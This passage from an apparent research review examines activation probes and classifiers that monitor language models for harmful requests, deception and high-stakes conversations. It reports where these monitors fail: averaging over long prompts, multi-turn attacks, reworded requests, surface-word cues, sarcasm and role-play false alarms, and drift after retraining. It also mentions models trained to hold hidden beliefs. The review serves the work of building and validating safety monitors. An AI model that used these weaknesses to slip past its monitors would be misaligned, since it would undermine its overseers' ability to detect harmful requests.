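In the second row, the classifier for Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts and 5.4% of the Dolly prompts. It was more likely to flag a harmless prompt than a harmful one, which a badly placed threshold can't fully explain. One possible reason is that the classifier learned to treat questions as harmful. That could separate the training data, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

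To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence patterns, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

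The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. The three tested this way recognized at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in each dataset. The evidence doesn't support Wang and colleagues' general conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They varied the layer and the type of classifier, but harm was always correlated with the form of the request in their training data. Adding harmless requests with the same form as the harmful ones might have led the same classifiers to a better direction.

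Training on more sources helps, although a gap remains. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) held out one of 13 datasets at a time. They cite an earlier study by Fomin in which AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on held-out datasets than on familiar ones. To improve transfer, they appended a short request to classify the user's message and read the activation at the end of the request. Average AUROC rose by 0.038 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.032 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.006 for Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was already high. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

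On Gemma, the appended request raised the AUROC on an unfamiliar source from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 without it. David and Fomin attribute Gemma's improvement to the separate directions for each source aligning with a shared direction. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that an instruction to give a verdict could help truth probes transfer. CARE looks for an invariant direction for harmful prompts, which neither Wang and colleagues nor David and Fomin did.

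### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a probe trained on such examples may learn to predict the model's refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model represents harmfulness and refusal differently, and note that researchers often use the refusal direction to predict harmfulness.

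Zhao and colleagues' main evidence comes from steering. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of harm. They also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal judgement of harm. A refusal direction would give lower scores after such training even though the requests were just as harmful.

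How much the harmfulness and refusal directions differ depends on the layer and the token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, they diverge most in the late layers, according to *HARC* (2026). Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last formatting token before the reply.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this distinction on 15 models. They treat a probe's score as a mixture of a judgement about the request and the model's plan to refuse. To tell these apart, they compare two models, A and B, on the requests where only one of them refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's probe predicts A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the same for B. Then

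Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both probes gave the same scores, based only on the request, the two AUROCs would sum to 1, as they do for the opposite labels in Jayabahu's game. Π would then be 0. A positive Π means that the probes follow their own models' decisions.

Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, checks whether an activation is closer to the average harmful or the average harmless example. Its Π was only 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A model's own probability of starting with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45.

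Mishra and colleagues then tested the detectors on 2,248 reworded requests whose wording suggests the opposite of their true label. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, about 4.5%. The values are medians over the models.

| Detector | AUROC for harm | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | not applicable | 32% |
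| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 40% |

On familiar data, all the activation detectors scored at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class did about as well as a classifier using a standard text embedding. On one type of rewording, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the classifier's, with a clear improvement in all 15 models.

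The 44% in the third row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and many of the others refused in different words. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from detecting refusals that the list missed. Developers most need a detector when the model is willing to help with a harmful request, and a detector that follows the refusal decision is least useful in those cases.

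### What failed when Google built probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the detectors mostly on short prompts, then tested them on new data that included conversations and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each detector missed and the share of long harmless prompts it flagged. The last column is an error rate over all the tests in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

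| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
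| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The first two probes learn a linear direction in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. The failure on long prompts therefore comes mainly from the averaging. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but about −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

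Taking the maximum avoids this but creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens. One of the maximum-based probes that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It was trained without any long prompts but performed almost as well as the attention probe that was trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

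Even with better aggregation, the rolling probe missed 26% of the synthetic multi-turn attacks in the test set, though its training data included such attacks. The new probes were also still unreliable against deliberately adversarial prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the prompts where the probe was uncertain. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than sending all of them, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

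### High-stakes conversations and scarce examples

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of which contained text written by people. The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91.

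The training data may explain why these probes transferred better than those of Wang and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues varied the tone, length, language and style of the examples, and removed those that a classifier could sort by individual words. The probe still depended somewhat on individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes.

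An AUROC above 0.91 is still too low for a monitor that acts on its own. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The test sets were half high-stakes, a larger share than in real traffic. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct. That rate may be acceptable if a second monitor checks the alerts.

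Fine-tuning the probe on 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets improved it significantly. With more of these conversations, it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same task. The original synthetic data remained useful even with 256 labelled conversations.

A developer may have only a few positive examples of a rare behavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negative examples help with spam detection as well as honesty. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on 1,750 legitimate emails instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by an average of 0.045. The benefit didn't carry over well to text messages, which the probes had not seen in training. AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam emails, both measures got worse.

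Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but increasing them tenfold or more made the probes worse. The probes seemed to learn the style of the synthetic text.

### False alarms on sarcasm and recital

A detector can also fail by reacting to harmless text that resembles its target. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper about standards of evidence in misalignment research. They applied the two deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to cases where Llama 3.3 70B said false things without trying to mislead anyone.

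Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies when the model was sarcastic, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or recited a line as an actor. They flagged less than 36% of the replies when it paraphrased or translated a deceptive line. When the model played a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies and the prompt-pair probe flagged 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, falsehood or the topic of deception, and can't isolate an intention to deceive. The difference between recital and translation is harder to interpret. In their examples, the model added comments about its translations, which could have lowered the reply's average score. False positive rates also depend on the threshold, so the results don't show whether the probes would score real lies higher than sarcasm. In deployment, though, the fixed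 threshold determines which replies are flagged, and a chatbot used for fiction or jokes would trigger these probes constantly.

### When training moves the direction

Updating the model changes its activations even if users' prompts stay the same. The earlier results on sycophancy suggest that post-training can change which kinds of falsehood share a direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how far a single direction moved between a base version of Qwen3 0.6B and a version trained with reinforcement learning on math problems.

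The direction separates reasoning problems from factual questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmfulness. Nabi used 400 prompts, matched the lengths of the two groups, and fitted a direction at each of the 28 layers in both models. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 for the difference of means and 0.445 for logistic regression. Probes fitted to the new model still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the model still contained the information, but the best direction for reading it had changed.

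Even so, an old probe could keep working. If the noise is equal in all directions, a direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the best one keeps 45% of the separation between the classes. How much this loss matters depends on how well the best direction separates them.

| Separation along the new direction, in standard deviations | AUROC, refitted probe | AUROC, old direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
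| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A subtle distinction may become unreliable after a large rotation that an easy one can survive. Nabi's distinction was easy, since a classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991. Nabi also used a publicly available second model instead of training one, so differences other than reinforcement learning could have contributed to the change. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness judgements survived fine-tuning, which suggests that some concepts are more stable. But Cooney found that training models to hold hidden beliefs made detectors much less accurate, even after refitting.

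### What a deployer can check

The most informative test before deployment holds out whole environments, such as a dataset, a language or a range of prompt lengths. The developer should choose the layer, the aggregation method and the threshold without using the held-out data. The tests should include harmless examples that share surface features with harmful ones, as Gupta and colleagues recommend in their checklist. Comparing the probe with a word-frequency classifier and with the model's own refusals, all at the same false positive rate, shows whether the probe adds anything.

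Developers should keep the probe frozen during these tests. *Legible Failures* (2026) did this for a probe that detects when a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together. In all six models tested, the frozen probe still detected these mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information changed. When two of these changes occurred at once, the probe did better in five of the six models, so developers should test combinations too.

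After every update to the model, the developer can run the same test prompts through the new version and compare the frozen probe with a refitted one.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ranking and error rates unchanged | works | the old direction still works | keep the probe |
| ranking unchanged, error rates changed | works | the scores have shifted | set a new threshold |
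| ranking worse | works | the direction has moved | use the refitted probe after testing it on held-out environments |
| ranking worse | fails | this activation no longer separates the classes linearly | try other layers and tokens, or another monitor |

Checking a strict threshold takes many examples. If the actual false positive rate is 1%, a test with 1,000 harmless prompts will produce about 10 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 3, so it could easily miss an increase to 1.5%. With 10,000 prompts, the test would produce about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the same increase would be clear.

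Harmfulness probes are easier to re-validate after a model update than lie detectors are, because the developer can reuse the labels. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model receives it. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, which an update can change, so the developer has to check a lie detector's labels again.
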